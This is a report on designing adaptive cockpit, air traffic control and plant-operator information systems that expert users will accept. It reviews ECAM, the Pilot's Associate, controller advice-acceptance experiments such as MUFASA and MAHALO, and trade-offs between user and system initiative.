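# Building adaptive information systems that users in high-consequence work will accept

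## What adaptive information systems are and why acceptance is hard

An adaptive information system is a computer system that works out what its user is doing and, without being told to, changes what it shows or which tasks it takes on. A simple example is the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) on Airbus airliners, which reports the state of the aircraft on two screens. The upper screen always shows engine readings and warnings. According to KLM UK Training's *Flight Phase Mode (ECAM)*, the lower screen shows the page for whichever of seven phases the aircraft is in, from pre-flight through take-off and cruise to post-landing. Pilots can press a switch to see something else, and KLM UK Training describes a panel with one switch for each of 12 aircraft systems.

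A rule with seven cases is easy to learn, but it accounts for very little of what may be happening. On 4 November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed during the climb out of Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with alerts from ECAM, the aircraft's monitoring system. The alerts often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The pilots arrived at a workable plan for landing only after they set the alerts aside and asked what on the aircraft still worked. ECAM could not assess the situation as a whole and adapt its instructions.

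The crew were right to stop following the display. Engineers have been trying since the 1980s to build one that could have coped. But a display that takes more of the situation into account is also harder for its users to predict, and people who do dangerous work have good reasons to dislike surprises.

### The terms

ECAM is an example of information automation, which selects, ranks, combines or presents information, whereas an autopilot acts on the aircraft itself. The distinction is not absolute, since Mosier and colleagues note that information automation may also make some decisions and carry them out. Even a program that only arranges a screen has a good deal of influence, because a pilot who acts on a filtered display is relying on how the information was filtered.

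An *adaptive* system decides when and how to change its displays or its share of the work, while an *adaptable* system changes only when the user tells it to. ECAM's automatic phase page is adaptive, and its row of switches is adaptable. Funk and Miller (2001), in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, take both terms from Oppermann's 1994 book *Adaptive User Support*. They also cite its finding that people with an adaptable system typically use a small fraction of the settings. Changing them takes effort at the time, or effort beforehand to learn how, so users make do with an arrangement that does not suit the job. The adaptive interface is meant to spare them that effort. Bennett (1997), in *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, describes its goal as anticipating what the user needs and supplying it with no explicit control input.

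An associate system is a more ambitious set of aids, built to behave together like a capable junior colleague who takes some initiative but follows the user's lead. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) explains that designers chose the word "associate", in contrast to "drone", "assistant" and "coach", because they wanted a highly competent machine with some authority to start things, or even to interrupt, but always in the service of the operator's goals. In one simulation, the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate detected a fuel transfer failure, traced it to a stuck valve, toggled the valve and informed the pilot. It could do so because the pilot had authorised that kind of repair before the mission.

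*Acceptance* here means a user's willingness to have the system and act on its output. Researchers measure it by ratings, by use, or by the share of the system's proposals that users take up. These measures can disagree, since what users say about a system may not match what they do with it. For that reason, Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* separates trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and an operator may trust an aid but still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

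Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. A high acceptance score is therefore good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. By the same standard, the Qantas crew's decision to drop the ECAM list counts as good calibration.

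### Why expert users are demanding

Miller and Dorneich use "high criticality" for work in which errors have larger and more immediate consequences for the person who makes them. A pilot who makes a mistake while manoeuvring or firing a weapon may die immediately or lose their career. This report uses "high-consequence" for such work and also for the work of controllers, plant operators and clinicians, whose errors mostly hurt other people. Users in all these jobs have long training and are personally accountable for the result.

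Long training gives people detailed expectations. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describes military cockpits as able to display information in many ways but bound by strict conventions, so that crews can carry their training from one aircraft to the next. Procedures exist for most situations so that a crew under pressure can fall back on them. Miller concludes that in cockpits, an interface composed afresh for each situation is unacceptable, however well it fits. According to Miller and Dorneich, the most widely deployed relative of the associate systems is Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip of the 1990s. Someone writing a letter lost a few seconds when it guessed wrong, but a helicopter crew under fire may not have a few seconds to work out why the map has changed.

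Miller and Dorneich argue that if pilots must answer for what the aircraft does, they must also have the final say over it, and that the laws of war require this in the use of force. They also report that operators were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it. An adaptive system takes over some control when the workload is high, which is when the user least wants to give it up.

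Even so, expert users are not hostile to automation as such. In 1994 aircrew, cockpit designers and software specialists met in Cambridge to discuss the "electronic crewmember". The proceedings, *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, eds., 1995), record that the aircrew would accept one in the cockpit if it gave them no surprises and they were always in charge. One of the papers describes nine aircrew who assessed a British prototype, the Mission Management Aid. They accepted at once that it should look after fuel and timing, but almost all of them resisted giving it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position or for electronic warfare (monitoring and countering threats). The assessment was a hands-off preview of a scripted mission, so it shows the crews' opinions rather than their behaviour.

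### From the Pilot's Associate to 2026

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Pilot's Associate in the mid-1980s for pilots of single-seat fighters, who had more information than they could absorb. They planned five expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, to cover mission planning, aircraft status, the outside situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. According to Good Science Project's history of the programme, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Lockheed's version diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission, advised on evasive action and released flares in a simulator in March 1988. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes.

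The engineers building the Pilot's Associate expected better computers to solve its speed problem, but other problems were harder to fix. Each expert system followed its own objective, and together they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so Lockheed's team added a structure of plans and goals from which the software could infer what the pilot was trying to do. Engineers now call this inference intent estimation. The software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres. Both contractors had demonstrated a full simulated mission by 1991, but the system never entered service.

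Geddes and Hammer (1990) describe the Pilot's Associate as a system that was to make expert recommendations during air combat without stopping to question the pilot. That design choice looks less sound in hindsight, because Funk and Miller, reviewing the programme a decade later, call it a critical mistake to make such a system too autonomous and admit that the Pilot's Associate was, to some extent, too autonomous.

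The Army's successor, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, ran from 1995 to 1999, cost nearly $80 million and ended in flight tests on a modified Apache helicopter. France, Britain and Germany had their own programmes. Cochran, Miller and Bullemer also considered the idea outside aviation. In *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants*, they asked whether an associate could help plant operators with process upsets. They estimated that preventable losses from these upsets were $20 billion a year or more in the United States.

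Associate systems had mostly deduced the user's intent from the mission plan and the aircraft's functions. By the early 2000s, a further line of work, "augmented cognition", was also using physiological sensors, including measures of brain activity, to detect overload, fatigue or stress and adjust the flow of information. Miller and Dorneich, who between them had worked on both, warned the newer field against relying too heavily on inferred states, because operators would feel out of control and might be right. They conservatively estimated that work on associate systems up to 2006 comprised more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries, at a cost of $240 million. That cost is a rough figure, since they value the two original Pilot's Associate contracts at about $40 million each, whereas Good Science Project reports DARPA awards of $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to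 McDonnell. The companies' offer to pay half the costs would explain only part of the difference.

This money produced more knowledge than equipment. Mosier and colleagues judged in 2017 that earlier attempts at task managers and decision aids for pilots had not produced robust, fully functional systems. They also sorted more than thirty existing and planned cockpit information tools by who controls the division of tasks. They classed two as adaptive and even ECAM, taken as a whole, as adaptable. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that automation that adjusted its role in real time generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. However, few studies had examined what happens when such automation fails, and designers had little guidance.

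In 2026, the assistants that developers propose for controllers, pilots and clinicians often use machine learning, which extracts patterns from data, whereas engineers in 1988 wrote rules by hand. Such an assistant may well guess the user's task more accurately than the Pilot's Associate did, but this helps only to the extent that users refused earlier systems because of wrong guesses. Users still have the same training and responsibility, and a learned pattern can be harder for them to anticipate than a written rule.

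### What adaptation costs the user

Funk and Miller thought wrong guesses were only part of the reason. They wrote that users in complex, high-consequence work are "very demanding and critical" of automation that departs from their standards and expectations, and that engineers have found it difficult to make systems correct enough for such users to accept. They based this on their experience of building cockpit aids, not on a survey or experiment. Their testimony is well informed, but it comes from a small group of people, since Miller also co-wrote several of the accounts drawn on above.

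Funk and Miller's explanation involves three quantities. *Adaptiveness* is how well the system fits itself to the needs of the moment. *Workload* is the user's effort, including the effort of managing the system. *Unpredictability* is the system's tendency to do things in ways the user did not expect or want, whether or not those ways were technically right.

Funk and Miller conclude that a system that must adapt to complex situations probably cannot both save its user work and be perfectly predictable. Suppose an emergency requires a pilot to see a series of different pages on a screen. If the pilot chooses the pages, none of them comes as a surprise, but each choice takes a hand and some attention. If the software chooses, the pilot's hands are free, but the hydraulics page may suddenly replace the electrical page, and the pilot has to work out why. The two designs could show the same pages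 at the same times, and so be equally adaptive, but the first would require more work from the pilot and the second would be less predictable. A design can also mix the two, for example by having the software propose a page and the pilot confirm it.

One easy way to avoid the acceptance problem is to build a system that adapts very little. ECAM's seven-phase rule requires no effort from users and doesn't surprise anyone who has learned it. But Qantas Flight 32 showed the limits of logic that cannot respond to the wider situation.

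Funk and Miller argue that users need more from an adaptive system than technically correct output. They give the example of a driver who decides, while talking to someone else, to stop for milk. The navigation system then says to turn right. It may have picked up the change of plan, or it may still be following the old route. The driver can't tell which, and so has no good reason to trust the instruction even if it is correct. Funk and Miller also ask whether a fighter pilot in combat would want an agent that always silently supplied the right information, and they think not. On their account, perfect intent estimation would solve only part of the problem, because the user still wouldn't know what the system had inferred or what it was about to do.

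The relation is a conceptual model, not a measured law. Funk and Miller say they "posited" it and present it in a drawing captioned "conceptual view". They give no units for adaptiveness or unpredictability and no data to plot. A proper test would hold adaptiveness constant, shift choices from the user to the machine in steps, and measure both effort and surprise.

It is also unclear how fixed an adaptive system's workload and unpredictability are. A page change that startles a pilot in the first week may be routine by the tenth. Some of the work can be moved to a quieter time, as it was when pilots authorised an associate's actions on the ground before a mission. In Miller's simulator trials of the Army's helicopter associate, eight pilots reported a lower workload with the system than without it and rated its behaviour as almost always predictable. This does not contradict the model, which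 rules out only perfect predictability, but it suggests that a design that keeps to familiar conventions can keep both workload and unpredictability low.

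## Finding out what users expect and why they refuse

Users reject adaptive systems for different reasons, and a change that addresses one reason may not address another. For example, an air traffic controller may believe the system's advice would work but prefer to solve the problem another way. Better calculations will not persuade that controller. Tailoring the advice to the controller's habits might, but it will not help if the advice is wrong. Designers therefore need to know why people refuse, and they can learn a good deal before building anything by studying how users do the job unaided.

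Interviews are the usual starting point, but experts often cannot explain their own choices. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) reports that air traffic controllers find it hard to say why they picked a solution, because to them it is "obvious" or "makes sense". Recordings of the same people at work provide some of the information that interviews miss.

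Most of the careful experiments come from en-route air traffic control, which handles aircraft between airports. A *conflict* is a pair of aircraft on course to pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The controller resolves it by changing the heading, speed or height of one or both aircraft. Several solutions are usually safe, so conflicts are useful for studying disagreement between a competent person and a competent machine.

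### Five causes of refusal

| Cause | What users say in interviews | What the logs show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | They name particular cases and what the system missed | Different users reject the same items, and events prove them right | Correct the data or the logic |
| It is right, but not how this user would do it | They agree it would work and describe another way | Users substitute another workable solution, often a small edit, and different users reject different items | Fit the user's conventions, or show why the system's answer is better |
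| The user refuses advice from any source | They want to reach their own view first, and feel the same about colleagues' advice | Refusals are about as common for good advice as for poor | Offer information, or a check on the user's own plan |
| The user is responsible without having authority | They ask who answers for the result and how to stop it | Use falls as the system gains power to act, even when it makes few errors | Let users edit, reject and halt |
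| The system adds work | They call it one more thing to check | Responses are slow, advice expires unanswered, and use drops at busy times | Cut the number of outputs and the steps needed to judge them |

A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" is not enough to separate these causes. It also needs to include the advice, how long the user spent considering it, what the user did instead and the outcome. Even then, wrong advice and unwelcome advice can look alike, because the user's own action removes the problem before anyone can see whether the advice would have worked. Engineers can find out by replaying the recorded traffic in a simulator with the rejected advice carried out.

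The Qantas crew who set aside their alerts had been getting wrong output. Westin (2017) writes in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis on why controllers accept or reject advice, that researchers have often blamed similar faults, unreliable predictions and false warnings, for refusals of conflict-resolution aids. But Westin also cites a study of the User Request Evaluation Tool, an American aid for detecting conflicts, which concluded that controllers rejected the tool in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed them.

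According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), programs that search for the mathematically best route often produce routes that satisfy every constraint but look erratic or robotic to controllers, who expect standard flows and tidy headings. Such routes are also harder to put into the standard phrases that controllers speak to pilots. A refusal that looks like a matter of taste may therefore have a sound practical reason, because the clearance would take longer to say and be easier to mishear.

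The European agency EUROCONTROL tried to avoid the problem with its Controller Resolution Assistant, which drew on a library of controllers' own strategies to offer a ranked list of solutions. Westin reports that experienced controllers liked it overall in small trials, but they kept checking whether the solutions would work and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Preferences also varied by place, with controllers in Lisbon tending to turn aircraft and those in Malmö tending to change the aircraft's altitude.

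Even a single piece of advice can add work. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a project summary from the European Commission's research database, points out that an air traffic controller who receives advice must take it in and compare it with their own plan, in addition to devising that plan. Advice that arrives after the controller has decided what to do therefore saves no work.

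Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, write that "bearing responsibility without having authority is not the best position to be in". In their trials, controllers could accept advice as given, change it by a few degrees, change it more substantially or, in one of two simulations, reject it and work with the other aircraft. Controllers generally liked this freedom. Cocchioni and colleagues think it is worth the slight loss of performance when a controller makes a good solution worse. This is their opinion, since the trials did not compare controllers with and without this freedom.

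### The replay experiment

*Strategic conformance* is the degree to which a system's solution and apparent reasoning match those the individual user would choose. To measure its effect, researchers need advice that is certain to match what the user would choose, which no algorithm can guarantee. The European project MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) instead recorded controllers' solutions and later played them back, presented as a machine's. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) is an early report of this work, and Westin's thesis describes the method in full.

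Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were finishing training for them and one worked in a tower. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in four two-minute scenarios, each shown four times with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so that nobody would recognise a repeat. Over the next two weeks the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.

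In the final week the same controllers faced the same conflicts again, this time with an "automation advisory". Half the time it proposed the controller's own earlier solution, and half the time a colleague's, which also worked but moved a different aircraft or used a different type or direction of manoeuvre. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice and could then do something else. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Afterwards the controllers reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

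Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own solutions (4.9 seconds on average, versus 5.9) and agreed with them more strongly. Both kinds of advice were safe, so errors in the output can't explain the gap in acceptance.

Yet the controllers had also refused about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports 61 refusals out of 256, or 23.8%, while Westin's thesis reports 64, or 25%. The thesis figure fits the other results better, because 64 refusals leave 192 acceptances, which add to the 145 acceptances of colleagues' solutions to make the reported total of 337 out of 512.

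In these conditions, replaying a perfect copy of each controller's past choices scored 75%, so 75% is a fairer benchmark for other advisers than 100%. A new adviser that scored 70% in the same test would have covered nearly three quarters of the distance between a competent colleague (56.6%) and a copy of the user (75%), since (70 − 56.6) / (75 − 56.6) ≈ 0.73.

The same figures show that personalisation can be expected to prevent only some refusals. Controllers refused 111 of their colleagues' solutions and 64 of their own, so replacing every colleague's solution with the user's own would have prevented about 47 of the 111 refusals, which is less than half.

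This rate is the most that a system could expect from imitating its users, though one that found solutions they liked better than their own could exceed it. If the 256 decisions were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 70% and 80%, but they came from only sixteen people, so the real uncertainty is wider. Taking both kinds of advice together, controllers accepted 74.6% in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, the reverse of what one would expect if the advice mainly added work. Westin suggests that under time pressure controllers may not have evaluated the advice fully, in which case some of the extra acceptance is undesirable.

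The experiment was also meant to test whether the system's authority mattered. When the 15 seconds ran out, the system carried out its advice in one condition and did nothing in the other. The researchers found no difference between the conditions and merged them. But controllers seldom let the time run out, so they rarely experienced the system acting without them.

### Why controllers refused their own solutions

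One explanation is that controllers are inconsistent, so a replay of what they did three weeks ago may not match what they would do today. If they accept all advice that does match, and accept the rest as often as they accepted colleagues' solutions, then 0.75 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.566, where *m* is the share of replays that still match. This gives *m* = 0.42, so more than half of the replays would have had to differ from what the controller wanted.

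The recordings from the first week make such a high figure believable. Westin called a controller consistent in a scenario if at least three of the four repeats showed the same pattern. Only two of the sixteen controllers were consistent in all four scenarios. In one scenario, only one controller was consistent when the direction of the manoeuvre also had to match.

Westin concludes that controllers are consistent in their broader choices, such as whether to move one aircraft or both. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because controllers only had to make the same choice at least three times out of four to count as consistent. Someone tossing a coin would meet that standard 62.5% of the time, and between 56% and 81% of the controllers met it, depending on the scenario. Controllers were much more consistent about which aircraft passed ahead, reaching 94% and 100% in two scenarios.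 However, the geometry of those conflicts favoured one arrangement, so the agreement may reflect the traffic more than personal style.

Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, repeated the exercise with nine Swedish trainees and five experienced controllers, using a symmetrical conflict that favoured no solution. Every participant was consistent by at least one of four definitions, though having four definitions made this easy to achieve. Eleven of the fourteen were consistent in whether they steered an aircraft in front of the other or behind it, compared with about nine expected by chance. All five experienced controllers were among the eleven, so a settled style may come with practice. Six of the fourteen varied the timing of their first action by 22 to 35 seconds across the four repeats,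 in a conflict that left them only 104 seconds to act.

Perhaps, instead, controllers dislike being advised, or dislike being advised by a machine. MUFASA's results count against a general dislike of advice, since controllers who refused advice on principle would have had no reason to favour their own solutions. To test the dislike of machines, the researchers gave the five experienced Swedish controllers similar advice, labelled sometimes as coming from another air traffic controller and sometimes as coming from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice. With so few refusals and only five participants, the study could not show whether the label mattered. In a questionnaire, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser and thought its solutions safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

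The experiment with the nine trainees tested whether the display led them to reject advice. One version showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and a fuller version showed the safe combinations of heading and speed. Trainees said the fuller display made the advice easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. The difference was in the same direction as in MUFASA, but *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that it was not statistically significant.

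Inconsistency is the best supported of these explanations, though nobody has confirmed it. The replays may also account for some of the refusals. According to Westin, Borst and Hilburn, MUFASA's "own" solutions were a mixture of exact copies and averages over the four repeats, and an average may not match anything the controller did. A sharper test would check whether the controllers who varied most in the first week also refused their own solutions most often in the last.

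### Personal, average and optimised advice

A real product cannot simply replay past solutions, because it has to advise on conflicts the user has never met. MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), a successor project, tried to build advisers that could handle such conflicts. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, and they analysed data from 32 of them. Cocchioni and colleagues give the total number of controllers as 35 in one place and 36 in another.

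Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. *Personal* advice followed the individual controller's habits, and *group* advice came from a neural network trained on the controllers' pooled solutions. *Optimised* advice came from a program that learned by trial and error, without using the controllers' solutions, to keep aircraft apart with the least deviation from their routes. Some weeks later the controllers saw two of the conflicts again, nine times each, so that every kind of advice appeared at three levels of *transparency*. The lowest level showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

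| Simulation and conflict | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Controllers' agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

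According to CORDIS, personalisation had a real effect, "but not in a uniform direction". In the first Italian conflict, the controllers preferred the optimised advice. At the lowest level of transparency, they also rated it as closer to their own solution than the personalised advice, which was meant to imitate them but had evidently missed part of their approach.

The reason is probably a shortage of data. The researchers had only six examples of how each controller handled each conflict, and neural networks trained on individuals performed too poorly to use. They instead based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's record, but most controllers varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. MAHALO therefore shows how hard it is to capture a person's preferences, but it is a weaker test than MUFASA of what happens when a system does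 capture them.

Its most useful finding comes from comparing controllers whose usual distance between aircraft was close to the one in the optimised advice with those whose usual distance was further from it. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation on screen, the typical controller in the closer group left the passing distance exactly as advised, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

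This comparison involved 84 tests (seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of transparency), so chance alone should have produced about four significant results. There were eleven, and in ten of those the closer group responded better. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although any single result might be.

Averaged over the kinds of advice, greater transparency did not make controllers more likely to accept the advice or agree with it more. In the second Italian conflict, however, as the display showed more, agreement rose for group advice and fell for personal and optimised advice. Westin and colleagues think the added detail let controllers compare the proposed distance with the one they preferred, so they liked the advice better if they saw a match and less if they saw a mismatch. If so, an explanation helps users judge advice and will sometimes lead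 them to refuse it.

### Matching the user or finding the best solution

Supporters of matching can point to the faster responses and higher acceptance in MUFASA. They can also argue that much of this work has no agreed best answer. For example, MAHALO's optimising program worked on the same two conflicts in both countries, but because the researchers gave it different options, it aimed for a gap of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Both gaps exceed the legal minimum of 5. How much further apart to keep the aircraft is a judgement about margin and delay, which either the engineer who sets up the program or the controller responsible for the traffic has to make.

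The main argument against matching a system to its user's style is that, as Westin warns, the user may trust it regardless of how well it performs. Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that such a system will sometimes just reproduce human errors. A controller who receives their own bad habit back as advice loses the benefit of a second opinion. Matching can also make teamwork harder, because controllers hand traffic over to one another and need to understand what a colleague was doing. The cockpit leaves even less room for individual style. Miller described crews as depending on shared conventions, and Westin names the flight deck as a place where uniformity may work better.

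Cocchioni and colleagues take a middle position, recommending that a system look for the best solution and adjust it to the individual where that is feasible and appropriate. They suggest passing distance as a suitable setting to adjust. This approach seems sounder because it limits personal preference to a range in which every choice is safe, and because a controller can set the distance directly instead of having a model estimate it from six examples.

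Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose a different compromise, in which the system closely matches the user's habits when it is new and gradually departs from them as trust grows. They call the idea hypothetical and did not test it. Its weakness is that the system's behaviour would change after users had come to rely on it, and Funk and Miller thought expert users would not forgive that kind of surprise.

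### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys are much cheaper than simulations and reach more people. Many draw on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why office workers took up new software. It predicts a person's intention to use a system from their ratings of its usefulness and ease of use. In 2012 Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle extended the model to automation by adding trust and the system's compatibility with the task. The MUFASA project developed its own model, in which experience with a system keeps changing the user's trust, so a rating taken before the first use soon goes out of date.

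These models are good at showing which general attitudes go together. They are less suited to a controller who has no say in whether the equipment is installed and has a few seconds to accept or refuse each piece of advice. Someone may rate a system as useful and easy to use and still be right to refuse a particular recommendation.

Surveys can show at what point a profession stops accepting automation. In 2012 Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson asked controllers about different degrees of automation and described a "tipping point" after which controllers no longer accepted it, which came when the automation took over their decisions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn likewise observed that, across several fields, acceptance falls as automation gains authority to decide. But such answers are about imagined systems, and controllers who have worked with a real one may answer differently.

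Feltman, Kelley and Curry (2018) surveyed 214 US Army helicopter pilots for *Army Aviators' Perceptions of Advanced Cockpit Aircraft* and compared those with fewer than 500 flight hours with those who had more. Of the more experienced pilots, 84% agreed that advanced cockpit systems can get you into trouble as easily as out of it, compared with 77% of the less experienced. Some 45% of the more experienced pilots and 34% of the less experienced agreed that some pilots will misuse such systems to stretch the boundaries of safety. Feltman and colleagues read these differences as a sign that experience brings some distrust. However, they report no significance tests, and with fewer than a hundred pilots in each group, chance could produce gaps of this size.

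The overall answers are more informative than the comparison. Most pilots in both groups thought the systems could cause trouble, but most also disagreed that the systems would make flying less safe. People can reasonably hold both views, and we can't tell from either whether a pilot would follow a particular instruction from a given display. The survey also used a convenience sample, with most respondents filling in the form at briefings on a single base.

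A questionnaire can correct a misleading impression from a log. Two of the five Swedish controllers who accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice told the researchers, when asked, that they had accepted advice they did not agree with. The log alone would have suggested that all five were satisfied.

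## Deciding what the system may change and who decides

Designers can prevent some refusals before they write any software by limiting what the system may do. For each function, they have to decide which part of the work to automate and who may start a change: the user, the system, or the system with the user's consent.

Mosier and colleagues reproduce a well-known scale that combines these decisions. The engineer Thomas Sheridan set it out in 1992, and its ten levels of automation run from a human who decides everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the user approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the user vetoes it in time. The scale describes authority well, but not the actions that authority covers. No single level describes a program that may collect weather reports but not change the route.

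### Which part of the work to automate

Mosier and colleagues divide the work into four stages: noticing information, combining it into an assessment, choosing an action and carrying it out. If an aircraft is leaking fuel, for example, a system could highlight the falling reading, diagnose a leak, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. The *degree* of automation rises as the system takes on later stages and needs less from the user within each.

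Automating a later stage can save more work, but it can also leave the user less able to catch a mistake. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots flew through icing conditions in a simulator. One aid showed where ice was building up, and another told the pilots how to respond. Both aids helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, performance suffered more among the pilots who had received instructions. A pilot who is shown only where the ice is still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the display does not match the aircraft's behaviour.

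The same pattern appears across many tasks. O'Hara and Higgins report a meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 studies and found that a higher degree of automation improved performance when the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. How much to automate therefore depends on how often the system will be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

Choosing may be riskier to automate than acting, even though acting comes later. In a 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber, people performed best when they assessed the situation and thought of the options themselves, and the computer only helped carry out their decisions. Kaber and colleagues (2005) found something similar with students in a simulated air traffic control task, where automation that switched on when workload rose helped more with gathering information and carrying out actions than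 with analysis and choice.

There are exceptions when time is very short. When a pilot is seconds from a collision, acting quickly on a good option matters more than finding the best one. A command such as "climb, climb" gets a quick response, though Mosier and colleagues point out that it may not be the best option.

A system can also have more freedom to change the information it presents than to take action. O'Hara and Higgins describe plans by NuScale, an American designer of small nuclear reactors, for automatic reactor shutdowns. The software would silence the affected unit's alarms and rearrange the large overview display without asking. But if the coolant needed more or less boron, which controls the reaction, the software would only recommend a change, which the operator could accept, modify or reject. This division is sensible as long as a wrong display does little harm. Silencing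 alarms is harder to justify, because an operator may never learn of a problem that the software has hidden.

### Who starts a change

The table compares the main ways of starting a change on the two drawbacks in Funk and Miller's model, workload and unpredictability. The entries are inferred from the model, not measured.

| Arrangement | Cost in workload | Risk of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for each change | Highest, and often at the busiest time | Very low |
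| The user calls a plan and sets limits on it | Some effort at the start, little afterwards | Low within the limits |
| The system proposes and the user confirms | The user must read and answer every proposal | Low, but a busy user may get no help |
| The system acts unless the user vetoes | The user must check each action before time runs out | Moderate, and high if the user misses the notice |
| The system acts and then informs the user | Lowest at first, but the user may have to undo the change | Highest |

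Computer scientists have argued over the same choice in ordinary software. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation" in the early 1980s, wanted users to see the objects they were working on and change them in quick, reversible steps, such as dragging a file into a folder. Users can then predict what each action will do, and they remain responsible for the result. Pattie Maes, who built software agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people faced too much information and too many tasks to handle by hand. She proposed agents that would learn a user's habits and then act on the user's behalf, for example by sorting mail. The two debated the question in public in 1997. Shneiderman was mainly concerned with unpredictability and Maes with workload, the two drawbacks in Funk and Miller's model.

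Highly trained users tend to agree with Shneiderman, perhaps even when the automation performs well. Itoh and Inagaki (2014) gave skilled drivers in a simulator three kinds of help avoiding a collision: a warning, a stiffer steering wheel, and a system that took over the steering. According to O'Hara and Higgins, taking over the steering was the most effective. The drivers found all three acceptable but rated the takeover lowest.

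Maes's side can cite Oppermann's finding that people with an adaptable system use few of its settings. The standard arrangement may have been good enough for them, so this does not prove that they needed an agent. But O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes deliberately skip such adjustments to save effort.

### Experiments on user control and system control

O'Hara and Higgins describe two experiments that compared the approaches directly. In one, Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several unmanned vehicles with low, medium or high automation. Either the students chose the level or the software changed it as their performance changed. Students performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves, but their workload was higher, a trade-off that Funk and Miller's model predicts.

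In the other experiment, Li and colleagues (2013) asked students to move a robot arm into position. They compared a fixed division of work, changes that the student started, changes that the software started when performance dropped, and a hybrid in which either could start a change and the student could override the software. The hybrid generally gave the best performance and the lowest workload, and the students preferred it. When only one side could start changes, they preferred to do it themselves. They felt more in control that way, and the software's unexpected changes had sometimes confused them.

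Neither experiment tested system control at its best, because the software waited for performance to drop and so could help only after something had gone wrong. Sebok and colleagues (2003) instead used brain activity to decide when to help students keep a moving target aligned. One group received help when the readings showed a rising workload. A second received help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked the target better and reported less workload than the other two. Since all three groups received help, the benefit came from its timing.

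However, these changes are hard to time well. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching between levels of automation harmed performance when task load was high, which is when most designers would want the software to intervene.

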